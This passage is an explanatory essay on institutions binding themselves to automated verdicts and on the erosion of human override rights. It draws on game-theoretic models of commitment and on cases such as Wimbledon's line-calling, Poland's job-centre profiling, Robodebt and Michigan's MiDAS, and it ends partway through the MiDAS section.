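# Binding commitments to automated verdicts and the erosion of human override

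## What is a binding commitment to an automated verdict?

A binding commitment to an automated verdict is an institution's advance decision to carry out whatever a machine or formula decides, without reconsidering each case. The Wimbledon tennis tournament made such a commitment in 2025, when it replaced its line judges with an electronic system and dropped the replay review that had let officials correct calls. TSN's *Wimbledon call wrong due to electronic system malfunction* reports that on 6 July the system was off by mistake for three points. During that time, a shot by Sonay Kartal landed clearly out, and the umpire, with no review to turn to, ordered a replay of the point that her opponent should have won.

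An automated verdict is the output of a machine or formula that settles a particular case, such as a line call, a debt, an exam grade or a launch order. An override is a human decision that replaces or stops such a verdict. The idea of commitment comes from game theory. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) count an actor as committed when going back on a course of action would be impossible or would leave the actor much worse off. They call the commitment credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. A commitment device is an arrangement, beyond a bare promise, that makes going back impossible or harmful to the actor, such as a penalty clause, a law that only a large majority can amend, or a program that nobody can edit.

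A commitment to an automated verdict can bind an institution's staff or the institution itself. A ministry that makes its caseworkers follow a score restricts them but keeps its own freedom, since it can change the formula behind the score next month. If it writes that formula into a treaty, it restricts itself. People call both arrangements "binding", but the reasons for wanting them differ.

### The scale of binding

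Commitments to automated verdicts vary in strength. Six steps cover most of the range:

1. Advice, which has no effect until a person adopts it. Police in Durham, England, introduced a tool called HART in 2017 that rated people's risk of reoffending, and officers then chose between custody and rehabilitation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).
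2. A default that a person may change. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the operators of an automated US missile-defence system had one minute to override it, as Hammond and colleagues recount.
3. A default that a person may change only with written reasons. Polish caseworkers could alter the category that software gave an unemployed person, but the software recorded the change and expected a typed justification, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.
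4. Automatic execution with later appeal. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients debt notices that staff had often not properly reviewed, and left the recipients to dispute them afterwards.
5. Automatic execution that people can halt only system-wide. No supervisor can vet each order in high-speed trading as it happens, but an exchange can pause the market, as one did during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.
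6. Execution that nobody can stop. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out its own terms, and a US appeals court, in a ruling quoted in Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024), found that once such a contract becomes immutable "no one can reclaim control over it".

A verdict offered only as advice binds no one. Commitment begins, weakly, at the second step, from which point the verdict takes effect if nobody objects. Requiring written reasons adds an override cost, meaning whatever a person or institution must pay, justify or risk to override the verdict. When the only recourse is a later appeal, the debt or grade does its damage before any correction.

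The scale measures how hard a verdict is to resist, not how much a person can contribute to it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful test of that contribution, borrowed from computability theory. It models the machine as a program that can pause and put a question to a human. The question is "real" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs, and the power to abort the program does not count. If the program asks no real question, its supervisor can only stop it, which the paper calls "trivial monitoring". One real question, whose answer becomes the output, gives "endpoint action", and a longer exchange gives "involved interaction". In the paper's example, a driver whose route planner shows her one route to accept or refuse is merely monitoring, but if it shows several, she makes the final choice. By the same test, a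 Polish caseworker who replaced a category had more influence than a missile crew with a veto, even though only the caseworker had to explain herself.

People can disagree about where a real system belongs on the scale. Hammond and colleagues describe Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation after the loss of the leadership, as automatic and largely irrevocable, while in other accounts officers in a bunker would take the last step. More often, a system is hard to place because its daily use matches a different step on the scale from the one described in its manual.

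### Formal and effective override rights

A person has a formal override right when a law, contract or manual authorizes them to override an automated verdict. They have an effective override right when they can do so in practice, which requires time, information, skill, incentives and a working control.

Economists drew much the same line for human hierarchies. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a boss may always overrule a subordinate who proposes projects. Let *p* be the probability that the boss finds out what the projects are worth, and *q* the probability that the subordinate does. An informed boss picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. An uninformed boss with an informed subordinate accepts his proposal, which is worth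 α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far his interests match hers. With *g*(*p*) as the cost of finding out, her expected payoff is

*pB* + (1 − *p*)*q*α*B* − *g*(*p*).

The boss is rational to accept the proposal blind because she knows too little to choose for herself, a random pick could be disastrous, and α*B* is better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority over a share (1 − *p*)*q* of decisions, although the boss keeps formal authority over all of them. Anything that lowers *p* gives the subordinate more control, and Aghion and Tirole single out overload and urgency as causes.

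Their subordinate is a person who cares about perks and a career, as a formula does not, but the part of their argument about information still applies. A machine nearly always returns an answer, so *q* is close to 1 and its verdict stands unexamined in roughly 1 − *p* of cases. An official who has time to study only one file in twenty can effectively exercise the override right on just that file, despite formally holding it over all twenty.

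In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores objections by default. Good intentions go somewhat beyond what an effective override right requires, since someone can be able to override and choose not to. Incentives do belong in the definition, because an employer who punishes overrides takes away the ability to override, just as removing the stop button would. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also distinguishes the overseer's own capacity from the feasibility of intervening at a given moment, which depends on the effort, the delay, the damage to reputation and the harm that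 a mistaken intervention could do.

The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, in Arizona in March 2018, shows that a formal right to override can be of little use. Uber's safety driver could take the wheel at any time. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, misclassified her for about the next four seconds, and gave its first warning with 0.2 seconds left. The driver had been looking down since before the detection, after 19 minutes in which the car had needed no input from her. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Her inattention and the late warning both contributed, and it is hard to say how much an alert driver could have done.

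The opposite defect occurred when England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. Its external advisory group had expertise but neither sort of override right, and the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Poland's job centres show that a system's place on the scale can vary between offices and differ from the one set in law. Between 2014 and 2019 their software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The law put the software at the third step, a default that staff could change if they gave reasons. The EDPS reports heavy workloads, limited training and no clear guidance on when to override. It adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, which made the profile final in practice. Yet GISWatch's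 *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) found staff elsewhere who treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and some who adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted.

Legal tests can have the same flaw if they consider only whether a human took part. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a person who rubber-stamps every output is formally part of the decision but provides no meaningful oversight. A supervisor who handles few individual cases but monitors the system properly may provide more. Courts sometimes look beyond a human's formal role. Chiodo and colleagues cite the case of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, in which a human nominally had the final say but the judges treated the human as if they were only monitoring.

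### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It differs from the rational deference in Aghion and Tirole's model. An official is biased if she accepts the output when she could have checked it or already had evidence against it. If she had no time to check, she is overloaded rather than biased, and training her to be sceptical will achieve little.

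Ordinary records rarely show whether people deferred to an automated verdict or independently agreed with it. Durham's officers often followed HART's ratings, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias, but officers who judged each suspect independently would also have agreed with a reasonably accurate tool much of the time. The 2003 missile crew trusted the system in the minute it had to decide, and the battery shot down a British aircraft, killing the two people aboard. That outcome doesn't establish whether the crew had good grounds to trust the system at the time.

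Experiments can provide much stronger evidence of bias than a high rate of agreement, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. The EDPS summarises one, published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested classifications that they believed came from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was incorrect, and experienced readers were susceptible too. However, this was a reading exercise, without the pressure of patients waiting in a clinic.

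In the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act's provision on human oversight of high-risk systems, overseers are to remain aware of their "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on outputs. Awareness may be a weak remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A full waiting room and a pre-filled form can lead a caseworker to over-rely on outputs even if she knows about the tendency. Sterz and colleagues note the opposite error, in which people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override accurate outputs.

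### Overriding a case, halting a system, repealing a rule

"Human control" can refer to powers at three levels: overriding the system in one case, halting it entirely, or repealing the rule that gives it force. Under Article 14, an overseer should be able to disregard, override or reverse a particular output, and separately to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article does not list repeal, which is a power of legislatures, courts and governing boards.

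These powers require different knowledge. To override a case, an official needs to know, for example, that this claimant's income record is wrong. To halt the system, she needs to suspect a pattern of errors, and she will hesitate longer because a halt suspends correct verdicts along with mistaken ones. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore treats "stop-the-line" authority as a separate power to establish, with protection against reprisal for whoever uses it. Under the checklist, institutions should also record and analyse every override. A rising override rate (the share of verdicts that people change) is often the first sign that the fault lies in the system, so these records can help officials decide when to halt it. According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to function correctly should not be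 in production.

Repeal has the widest effect, but it is slow. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the legislation behind the profiling system violated the constitution. The government stopped using the system a year later, after it had been sorting people for five years. Ending it did not by itself restore help to people who had been denied it because of an earlier profile.

An institution can give up one of these powers and keep the others. Wimbledon's umpire could still stop the match, and the club could change its procedures for the following year, but nobody could review and correct a single call. Smart contracts allow a similar separation. The appeals court distinguished "mutable" contracts, which some party manages and may change, from immutable ones, which nobody can alter or remove, and it noted that a mutable contract can become immutable but never the reverse. Until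 a contract becomes immutable, somebody can still change the rule, even if no one can reverse a payment the program has already made. Afterwards, nobody can correct a decision, halt the program or change the rule. A claim that humans "remain in control" of a system is therefore uninformative unless it specifies which of these powers they keep. An institution that gives up case-by-case overrides should expect growing pressure for halts and repeals, because they will be the only remaining ways to respond to errors.

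### Fixed rules and learned models

Most of the systems in the historical record applied fixed rules that people wrote in advance, rather than learning from data as current AI models do. Poland's software scored each piece of information about a jobseeker from 0 to 8 and used the total to assign a profile, which a clerk could have done by hand. HART was an exception, a statistical model that its developers trained on past custody records.

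The older systems are still evidence about delegation, because much of what determines whether an override right survives does not depend on how the machine arrives at its output. Examples include whether a manager penalises overrides, how many files an official must clear in a day, and whether an appeal comes before or after the money is gone. The EDPS takes the same view and includes systems built on predefined rules in its account of automated decision-making.

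The evidence on detecting errors is weaker. A fixed rule treats identical inputs identically, so staff can learn over time which cases it handles badly, whereas a learned model may fail with no pattern a caseworker could learn. A more accurate model would also give officials better grounds to defer to it, making deference harder to criticise and lapses harder to notice. But the older systems, though simple, were not always transparent. Poland's labour ministry classed its scoring algorithm as "not public information" and refused to disclose it until an administrative court ruled in 2016 that it was public, two years after job centres began using it.

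## Why would an institution give up its right to overrule a machine?

An institution might give up its right to overrule a machine because people plan around what they expect it to do, and some benefits of a rule arrive only if they believe that no override will come. Without considering those expectations, giving up the right can look like a pure loss, since the institution could keep it and choose not to use it. Economists once thought much the same about monetary policy. Until 1977, as Stanley Fischer recalls, the case for fixed rules seemed weak because a government that liked what a rule prescribed could do it by discretion anyway. Other benefits, such as lower cost, need only a good default, which an institution can adopt while keeping its right to override.

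### Reasons that require binding

Time inconsistency arises when the best plan today is one the planner will later want to break. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, but once houses stand on the plain, dams and levees are worth their cost. If the government merely announces that it will build no defences, people who understand its incentives will build houses anyway, and army engineers will then build the levees. A law against building on the plain solves the problem. Patents address a similar problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expect that policy have less reason to invent.

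Their two-period model locates the difficulty. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions *x*₁ and *x*₂, and *S* measures social welfare. The first decision, *x*₁, depends partly on the π₂ that people expect. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes *x*₁ as given and sets

(∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂π₂) + ∂*S*/∂π₂ = 0.

The best advance plan adds a further term to the left-hand side:

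(∂*x*₁/∂π₂) [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)].

A government that decides late ignores the effect of expected policy on people's earlier decisions, weighted by the social value of those decisions, because by then people have already made them, for example by building houses. This can happen even when nobody is short-sighted or selfish. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the whole future and pursues an agreed goal, and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households.

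A binding rule, though, cannot respond to surprises. *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002) models society's loss as π²/2 − *b*(π − πᵉ)ε, where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that people expected, *b* is the weight on output, and ε is a shock that averages 1 and that people cannot foresee. A policymaker with discretion takes expectations as given and chooses π = *b*ε. People anticipate this and expect inflation of *b*, so the average loss is *b*²(1 − σ²)/2, where σ² is the variance of the shock. A zero-inflation rule gives a loss of zero, so discretion is better only when σ² exceeds 1.

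Debelle and Fischer observe in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* that time inconsistency was originally an argument for a monetary rule, which would require "just a technical institute" to carry it out. Many countries chose independent central bankers instead, a remedy that Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) describe as widely successful but recently under threat. The evidence for it is suggestive. Debelle and Fischer report lower inflation in industrialised countries with more independent central banks, but public dislike of inflation may explain both the independence and the lower inflation, and the pattern does not hold when developing countries are included. They also find that countries with more independent banks have tended to lose more output in recessions.

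Time inconsistency gives an institution a reason to bind itself to an automated verdict only if people behave differently beforehand because they expect an override. If a tax office is known to waive its software's late-filing penalties on request, people will file late and ask. If the software instead corrects arithmetic on forms, hardly anyone will add less carefully because an official might step in, so the office has no such reason to bind itself.

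Unlike Kydland and Prescott's clear-headed planner, Ulysses expected to lose his judgement when the Sirens sang, so he had himself tied to the mast. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, separates the reasons for self-binding from the devices that achieve it, and notes that anger can be either, since people bind themselves against their own anger and also work themselves into anger to get their way. Elster had earlier treated constitutions as self-binding, but he came to think that a friend's remark was closer to the truth: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. A minister who writes a formula into law may likewise be restraining her successors more than herself.

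Pelc (2026), in an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew can know whether to trust Ulysses's earlier orders or his later ones. Circe warned Ulysses about the Sirens in private, so the crew have only his word that his later orders will be the mad ones. Similarly, an official who asks to override a formula may be giving in to pressure, or she may have learned something its designers did not know. Self-binding is a sound reason to give up overrides only when the institution can predict that its later judgement will be worse, not just different. Even then, if the danger is haste, a compulsory delay or a second signature may be enough.

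In bargaining, an institution might give up this right to convince an opponent that it will not back down. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Claiming that $16,000 is his limit would not convince the seller, who knows he would pay more. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, which is more than he thinks it is worth, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. An agent with a strict price limit serves the same purpose if the board that set the limit cannot meet again for months. A machine that nobody can reprogram in time would be an ideal agent. The extreme application is automated nuclear retaliation, which researchers have studied in experiments.

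Schelling describes three ways the tactic can fail. If the seller cannot see the commitment, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. If the seller can reach the third party, he can pay to have the buyer released from the bet, and the two are back to haggling. If both sides commit at once to incompatible prices, there is no sale. With a machine, the person who holds the password is in the third party's position, and an opponent who knows she exists will bargain with her.

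Institutions may also bind themselves for a less admirable reason, which is to escape blame. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, traces the idea to the political theorist Jean Bodin, who argued that a monarch with independent judges avoids responsibility for unpopular but indispensable decisions. People often defend independent central banks in the same way, since a president who has no power over interest rates need not answer for them. An official who could have overridden a formula, by contrast, has to explain why she did not. But a minister who secretly keeps the right to override is as well protected as one who has none, as long as nobody finds out. A formula that makes bad decisions also protects the minister just as well as one that makes good decisions, while the public benefits only if the unpopular decisions were indispensable.

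### Reasons that a good default can satisfy

Sunstein distinguishes a rule, which settles the outcome of nearly every case in advance, from a presumption, which someone can rebut. He recommends choosing between them by weighing both the burden of making decisions and the harm from mistakes, though he warns that no single scale measures both. If the aim is to save money, a presumption usually achieves most of the savings. If officials need to review only 2% of a machine's verdicts, the institution avoids 98% of the work. Making the verdicts binding would save the remaining 2%, but those are the cases in which someone has found a reason to object. Binding has some value if the possibility of an override would bring in many more requests, but the reason is again that people respond to what they expect.

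Sunstein also mentions planning. A firm building a factory may care more about whether a pollution limit will still apply next year than about whether it is ideal. A default can help the firm plan if overrides are rare and follow published criteria, but not if the firm has to guess what an official will think.

Equal treatment is a less clear-cut reason to give up overrides. A formula gives the same output for the same inputs, while overrides allow favouritism and differences between generous and strict officials. But two claimants with the same recorded income may differ in ways the form does not capture, in which case giving them the same verdict does not treat them equally. An institution can allow overrides and still preserve most of the consistency by requiring written reasons and applying each successful override to similar cases. Giving up overrides entirely for the sake of equal treatment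 makes sense only if the institution cannot police favouritism and expects overrides to be less fair than the formula's mistakes. This can be hard to judge, as in Poland's job centres, where staff who adjusted a profile to suit the jobseeker may have been correcting the software or doing a favour.

### A commitment that can be broken at a cost

Few commitments are absolute. When Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint central bankers who dislike inflation more than the public does, referees objected that a government could revoke a bank's independence whenever it liked. Rogoff thought that making independence difficult to revoke might be enough. But when a commitment is difficult to reverse, policymakers are also less willing to make it. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that policymakers hold back from strong commitments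 because breaking them carries the heaviest penalties.

In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, presented in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, a policymaker appoints a conservative central banker and sets the penalty the policymaker would bear for dismissing the banker. The appointment lowers average inflation but makes the bank respond too weakly to output shocks. In ordinary times, the penalty outweighs the benefit of dismissal. After an extreme shock, the threat of dismissal becomes believable, and the banker gives in to the policymaker.

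Geraats (2005), in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, works through a version in which the government can override the bank's decision. If both sides have the same information, the government leaves the bank alone as long as

½(τ − π\*)² ≤ *C*,

where τ is the banker's inflation target, π\* is the inflation that the government would choose, and *C* is the override cost. The government therefore tolerates a gap of up to √(2*C*), which is 1 when *C* is ½. A banker who wants to go further stops at that limit, so the government never actually overrides, even though the threat changes policy. An override rate of zero can thus mean that the right is dead or that it is working perfectly. With a machine the second explanation is less likely. Unless its designers have programmed it to anticipate objections, a formula does not back down, and the official has to pay the cost and override it.

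A numerical example shows why making a rule moderately hard to override can be better than making overrides impossible or unrestricted. Suppose the rule causes a loss of 1 in ordinary cases, which make up 90% of the total, and a loss of 25 in the extreme cases that make up the other 10%. Discretion causes a loss of 4 in every case, because people expect officials to abuse it. The average loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4 if nobody ever overrides the rule, and 4.0 if officials can override it freely and always do.

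Now let an official override whenever the rule's loss exceeds her override cost. At a cost of 5 she accepts the rule in ordinary cases and overrides it in extreme ones, where the total loss is 4 from discretion plus the 5 she pays. The average is 0.9 + 0.1 × (4 + 5) = 1.8, about half the loss from never overriding. Other costs give different results:

| Override cost | When the official overrides | Average loss |
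|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Every case | 4.5 |
| 5 | Extreme cases only | 1.8 |
| 20 | Extreme cases only | 3.3 |
| 24 | Extreme cases only | 3.7 |
| 30 | Never | 3.4 |

If the override cost *C* is below 1, it does not deter the official in ordinary cases. The institution then has full discretion but bears the override cost every time, so its average loss is 4 + *C*. If *C* is above 25, she never overrides, and the loss returns to 3.4. Between these limits the average loss is 1.3 + 0.1*C*, which exceeds 3.4 once *C* passes 21. At a cost of 24, the institution would do better if she always followed the rule, but she still overrides in extreme cases because she compares 24 with 25 and ignores the loss of 4 that discretion adds.

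The best override cost in this example is just above 1, but a real institution would be unwise to aim so low, since a slight misjudgement would let officials override in every ordinary case. Schelling distinguishes real costs from transfers. Weeks of paperwork are a real cost, while a fine is a transfer, because someone else receives the money the official loses. If the override cost is purely a transfer, society's average loss is 1.3 for any cost between 1 and 25, which leaves more room for error. The example probably overstates the harm from discretion in one respect, because it keeps the loss at 4 even when overrides are rare, and people who see officials override only in emergencies should expect less abuse.

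Mihov and Sibert doubt that governments can set the penalty for overriding as precisely as Lohmann's result requires. They also point out that the public must believe both that the government will intervene in a crisis and that it will hold back otherwise. Their real-world examples rely on an escape clause, a condition set in advance under which a commitment may be suspended. New Zealand's government could override its central bank in an economic crisis, and the UK Treasury could instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". Nobody can define such circumstances exactly, so an opportunistic government may claim they exist whenever it wants to intervene.

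One proposed alternative is a committee in which some members always vote for zero inflation, while others would like to inflate but may vote for zero at first to build a reputation for toughness. A large shock makes that reputation less worth protecting, so the committee tends to respond to big shocks and ignore small ones without anyone having to override it. Institutions could not easily copy this by giving a machine a vote, because the arrangement depends on the public not knowing which members are inflexible, and everyone would know that the machine is.

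Ignorance can also deter overrides. In Geraats's model, a government that cannot see the economic data behind the central bank's decision is more reluctant to override it, even when doing so carries no other penalty, because it might make matters worse. An official who cannot see the basis for an automated verdict is in a similar position. This reluctance may help an institution that wants to discourage casual overrides, but it grows with the official's ignorance, regardless of how bad the verdict is.

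### Why a few human decisions can improve the rest

Lohmann's model reserves human judgement for extreme cases. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) gives a reason to keep it in ordinary ones, because the chance of facing a person can change what people tell the machine. In the model, a principal, such as a lender or an insurer, must act on a report from an agent with private information. The agent can send any message without direct penalty. Before the report arrives, the principal commits to a plan that assigns an action to each possible message. The plan decides the case with probability χ, the commitment probability. Otherwise, the principal is free to take whatever action seems best given the message. Iakovlev interprets χ as the share of cases that an algorithm decides, with people deciding the rest, so the system is fully automated at χ = 1.

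Full commitment offers the highest possible payoff. In one of Iakovlev's examples, an auditor scores a bank between 0 and 1 and wants to give high scores only to banks with high standards, which 40% of banks have. The bank wants a high score whatever its standards, but it dislikes risk, with satisfaction equal to the square root of its score. Under the auditor's best plan, a bank that reports high standards has a one-in-three chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, while a bank that reports low standards always scores 1/9. Either report is worth 1/3 to the bank, so it has no reason to lie. If banks tell the truth, the auditor's payoff is about 0.67, compared with 0.60 if she ignored their reports and gave every bank a 0.

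A bank that is indifferent between lying and telling the truth could choose its report by tossing a coin. The auditor, bound to her plan, would still have to treat the report as meaningful, and her payoff would fall to about 0.56, less than if she had never asked for one. More generally, Iakovlev proves that under full commitment there is always an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing) in which reports are uninformative. A principal who wants a guarantee must judge a plan by its worst equilibrium, and by that standard full commitment is never better than having no information. Leaving every case to human discretion has the same defect.

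Mixing the two can remove the uninformative equilibria. Suppose that a lender's applicants are either strong or weak, and that all of them want as large a loan as possible. An algorithm decides half the cases, granting a full loan to those who report "strong" and nothing to those who report "weak". A person decides the other half and lends more the likelier she thinks it is that the applicant is strong. For applicants to use both reports, the two must pay equally well. Writing *a* for the share of a full loan that the person grants after each report, this requires

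½ × 0 + ½ × *a*(weak) = ½ × 1 + ½ × *a*(strong),

so *a*(weak) must exceed *a*(strong) by 1. The person must give a full loan to everyone who reports "weak" and nothing to anyone who reports "strong". She will do that only if she is certain that applicants are saying the opposite of the truth. In equilibrium they are, and their reports, though all false, reveal everything.

In half of these decisions, the algorithm lends to exactly the wrong people. The damage shrinks as automation grows. The gap between the algorithm's rewards for the two reports must equal (1 − χ)/χ times the largest gap the reports can produce in the person's response. At χ = 0.99, the algorithm needs to favour one report by only about 1% of a full loan. It can use the information in the rest of its plan, for instance by offering some applicants a gamble and others a sure thing, as the auditor did. People therefore need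 to decide only a tiny share of cases, but the share cannot be zero.

The payoff that a mixed system guarantees may still be modest. In an insurance example with three types of applicant, the insurer's payoff is about 0.21 with no information and 0.23 in the worst equilibrium of the best mixed system. Full commitment could reach 0.27, but only if applicants cooperated. When there are two types, and only one way of reporting maximises the difference in the person's response, the mixed system can guarantee essentially the best payoff possible under full commitment.

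These results depend on several assumptions. The agent cares only about the decision, and what he knows does not change what he wants. This excludes a patient who wants surgery only if he is really ill. The principal has a single best action for nearly every belief, and the agent cannot gain from talk alone when the principal has made no commitment. A single pair of outcomes for the agent must also produce the largest gap that reports can create in the person's response. The most questionable assumption is that agents never all send the same message. Iakovlev acknowledges that no system in the model can prevent this, but excludes it, citing experiments in which people seemed averse to such behaviour. The guarantee would not apply in a benefits office where every claimant has learned to tick the same box.

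The arrangement also faces practical obstacles. Applicants must not know whether a human reviewer or the algorithm will decide their case, and the algorithm has to offset the reviewer's expected response, sometimes by penalising a good report. A public agency would struggle to defend either practice as equal treatment. Reviewers must also interpret reports themselves, because if they copy the algorithm's answer, the institution has in effect set χ to 1, however many cases its staff nominally decide.

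## What happened when agencies let software issue debts and fraud findings?

A welfare agency in Australia and another in Michigan let software issue debts and fraud findings that took effect unless the accused person resolved them in time. Both agencies mainly wanted to save or recover money, and they might also have done so if the software's verdicts had been defaults that staff could reject. Both later withdrew most of the verdicts.

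### Robodebt: debts from averaged income

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme popularly known as "Robodebt" from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Benefit amounts depended on what the recipient earned each fortnight. Before the scheme, when a recipient's reported earnings did not match tax records, officers investigated by hand and could ask the employer for payslips. The department had sometimes averaged incomes too, but never in the way it proposed for Robodebt, according to a later Royal Commission's (public inquiry's) findings reproduced in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

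The scheme removed the officer's inquiry and required the recipient to explain the mismatch. The government made this change mainly to save money. It expected a package of measures in its 2015 budget to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The social services minister had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the Commission found that pressure for savings spread down through the management of both departments involved.

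The software took a person's employment income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of a longer period, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages to $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits.

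If, for simplicity, the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she was entitled to the full $600 because she had no earnings, but the averaged income of $1,000 would reduce her entitlement to $100. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $500 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of $6,500, when she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but that doesn't reduce the debt, because she received no benefit then.

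Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage. Under the simplified benefit, it also works for someone whose earnings alternate between $200 and $600, because the benefit falls at a constant rate across that range. It fails when people move between benefits and jobs that pay too much for them to qualify, as many recipients do. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students are particularly likely to have uneven earnings, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

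If the recipient did not explain the mismatch, the department treated the computed amount as a debt. The scheme covered income from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so some people had to account for earnings from at least five years earlier. The department collected the debts by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds and money from bank accounts, and using private debt collectors.

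In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law's fortnightly income test. A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the law would need to change. Within weeks, however, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed, did not mention averaging, and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The Commission concluded that the social services minister allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the legal position had apparently reversed.

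Recipients exposed the error again by appealing to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. The tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but each ruling settled only one person's debt and could not halt the system. The department could accept the loss and go on averaging everyone else's income. Recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) indicate that the officials who could have halted the system had no reliable way of learning how often the department was losing. The commission called for the publication of important first-instance welfare decisions and a system to bring them to senior officials' attention. It also wanted departments to stop leaving legal advice in draft indefinitely.

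By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it in early 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality became apparent. Instead, the Commission found, the human services minister used the media in a way that discouraged criticism and undermined the credibility of complaints. In November 2019, the month recipients filed a class action, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income.

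The Australian government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for the debts it raised under the robo-debt scheme. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts those debts at no less than $1.763 billion, asserted against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them paid back some $751 million. ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* reports that the first round of redress consisted of $721 million in refunds, $398 million in cancelled debts and $112 million in compensation.

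When the court approved that settlement in 2021, the judge saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, many of them new to the recipients' lawyers. Recipients used the documents to allege misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. No court tried the allegation, but it led to a second settlement of up to $548.5 million on top of the first. The court approved the second settlement in June 2026. Part of the money is for people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, where a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death.

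The New Daily (2026) gives the total cost to the government as more than $2.4 billion. The two settlements come to about $660 million, and adding the wrongful debts brings the sum to about the same amount. If the total was calculated this way, nearly three quarters of it is money the government was never entitled to. The Royal Commission was a further cost, with a budget of about $30 million according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

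### MiDAS: fraud findings from silence

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Staff had previously decided whether an overpaid claimant had also committed fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounts in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* that staff avoided fraud findings because they considered them too punitive, and that a consulting firm called CSG urged the agency to change this culture.

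The agency was short of money. In 2010, after the recession, it owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. State auditors had also found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years.

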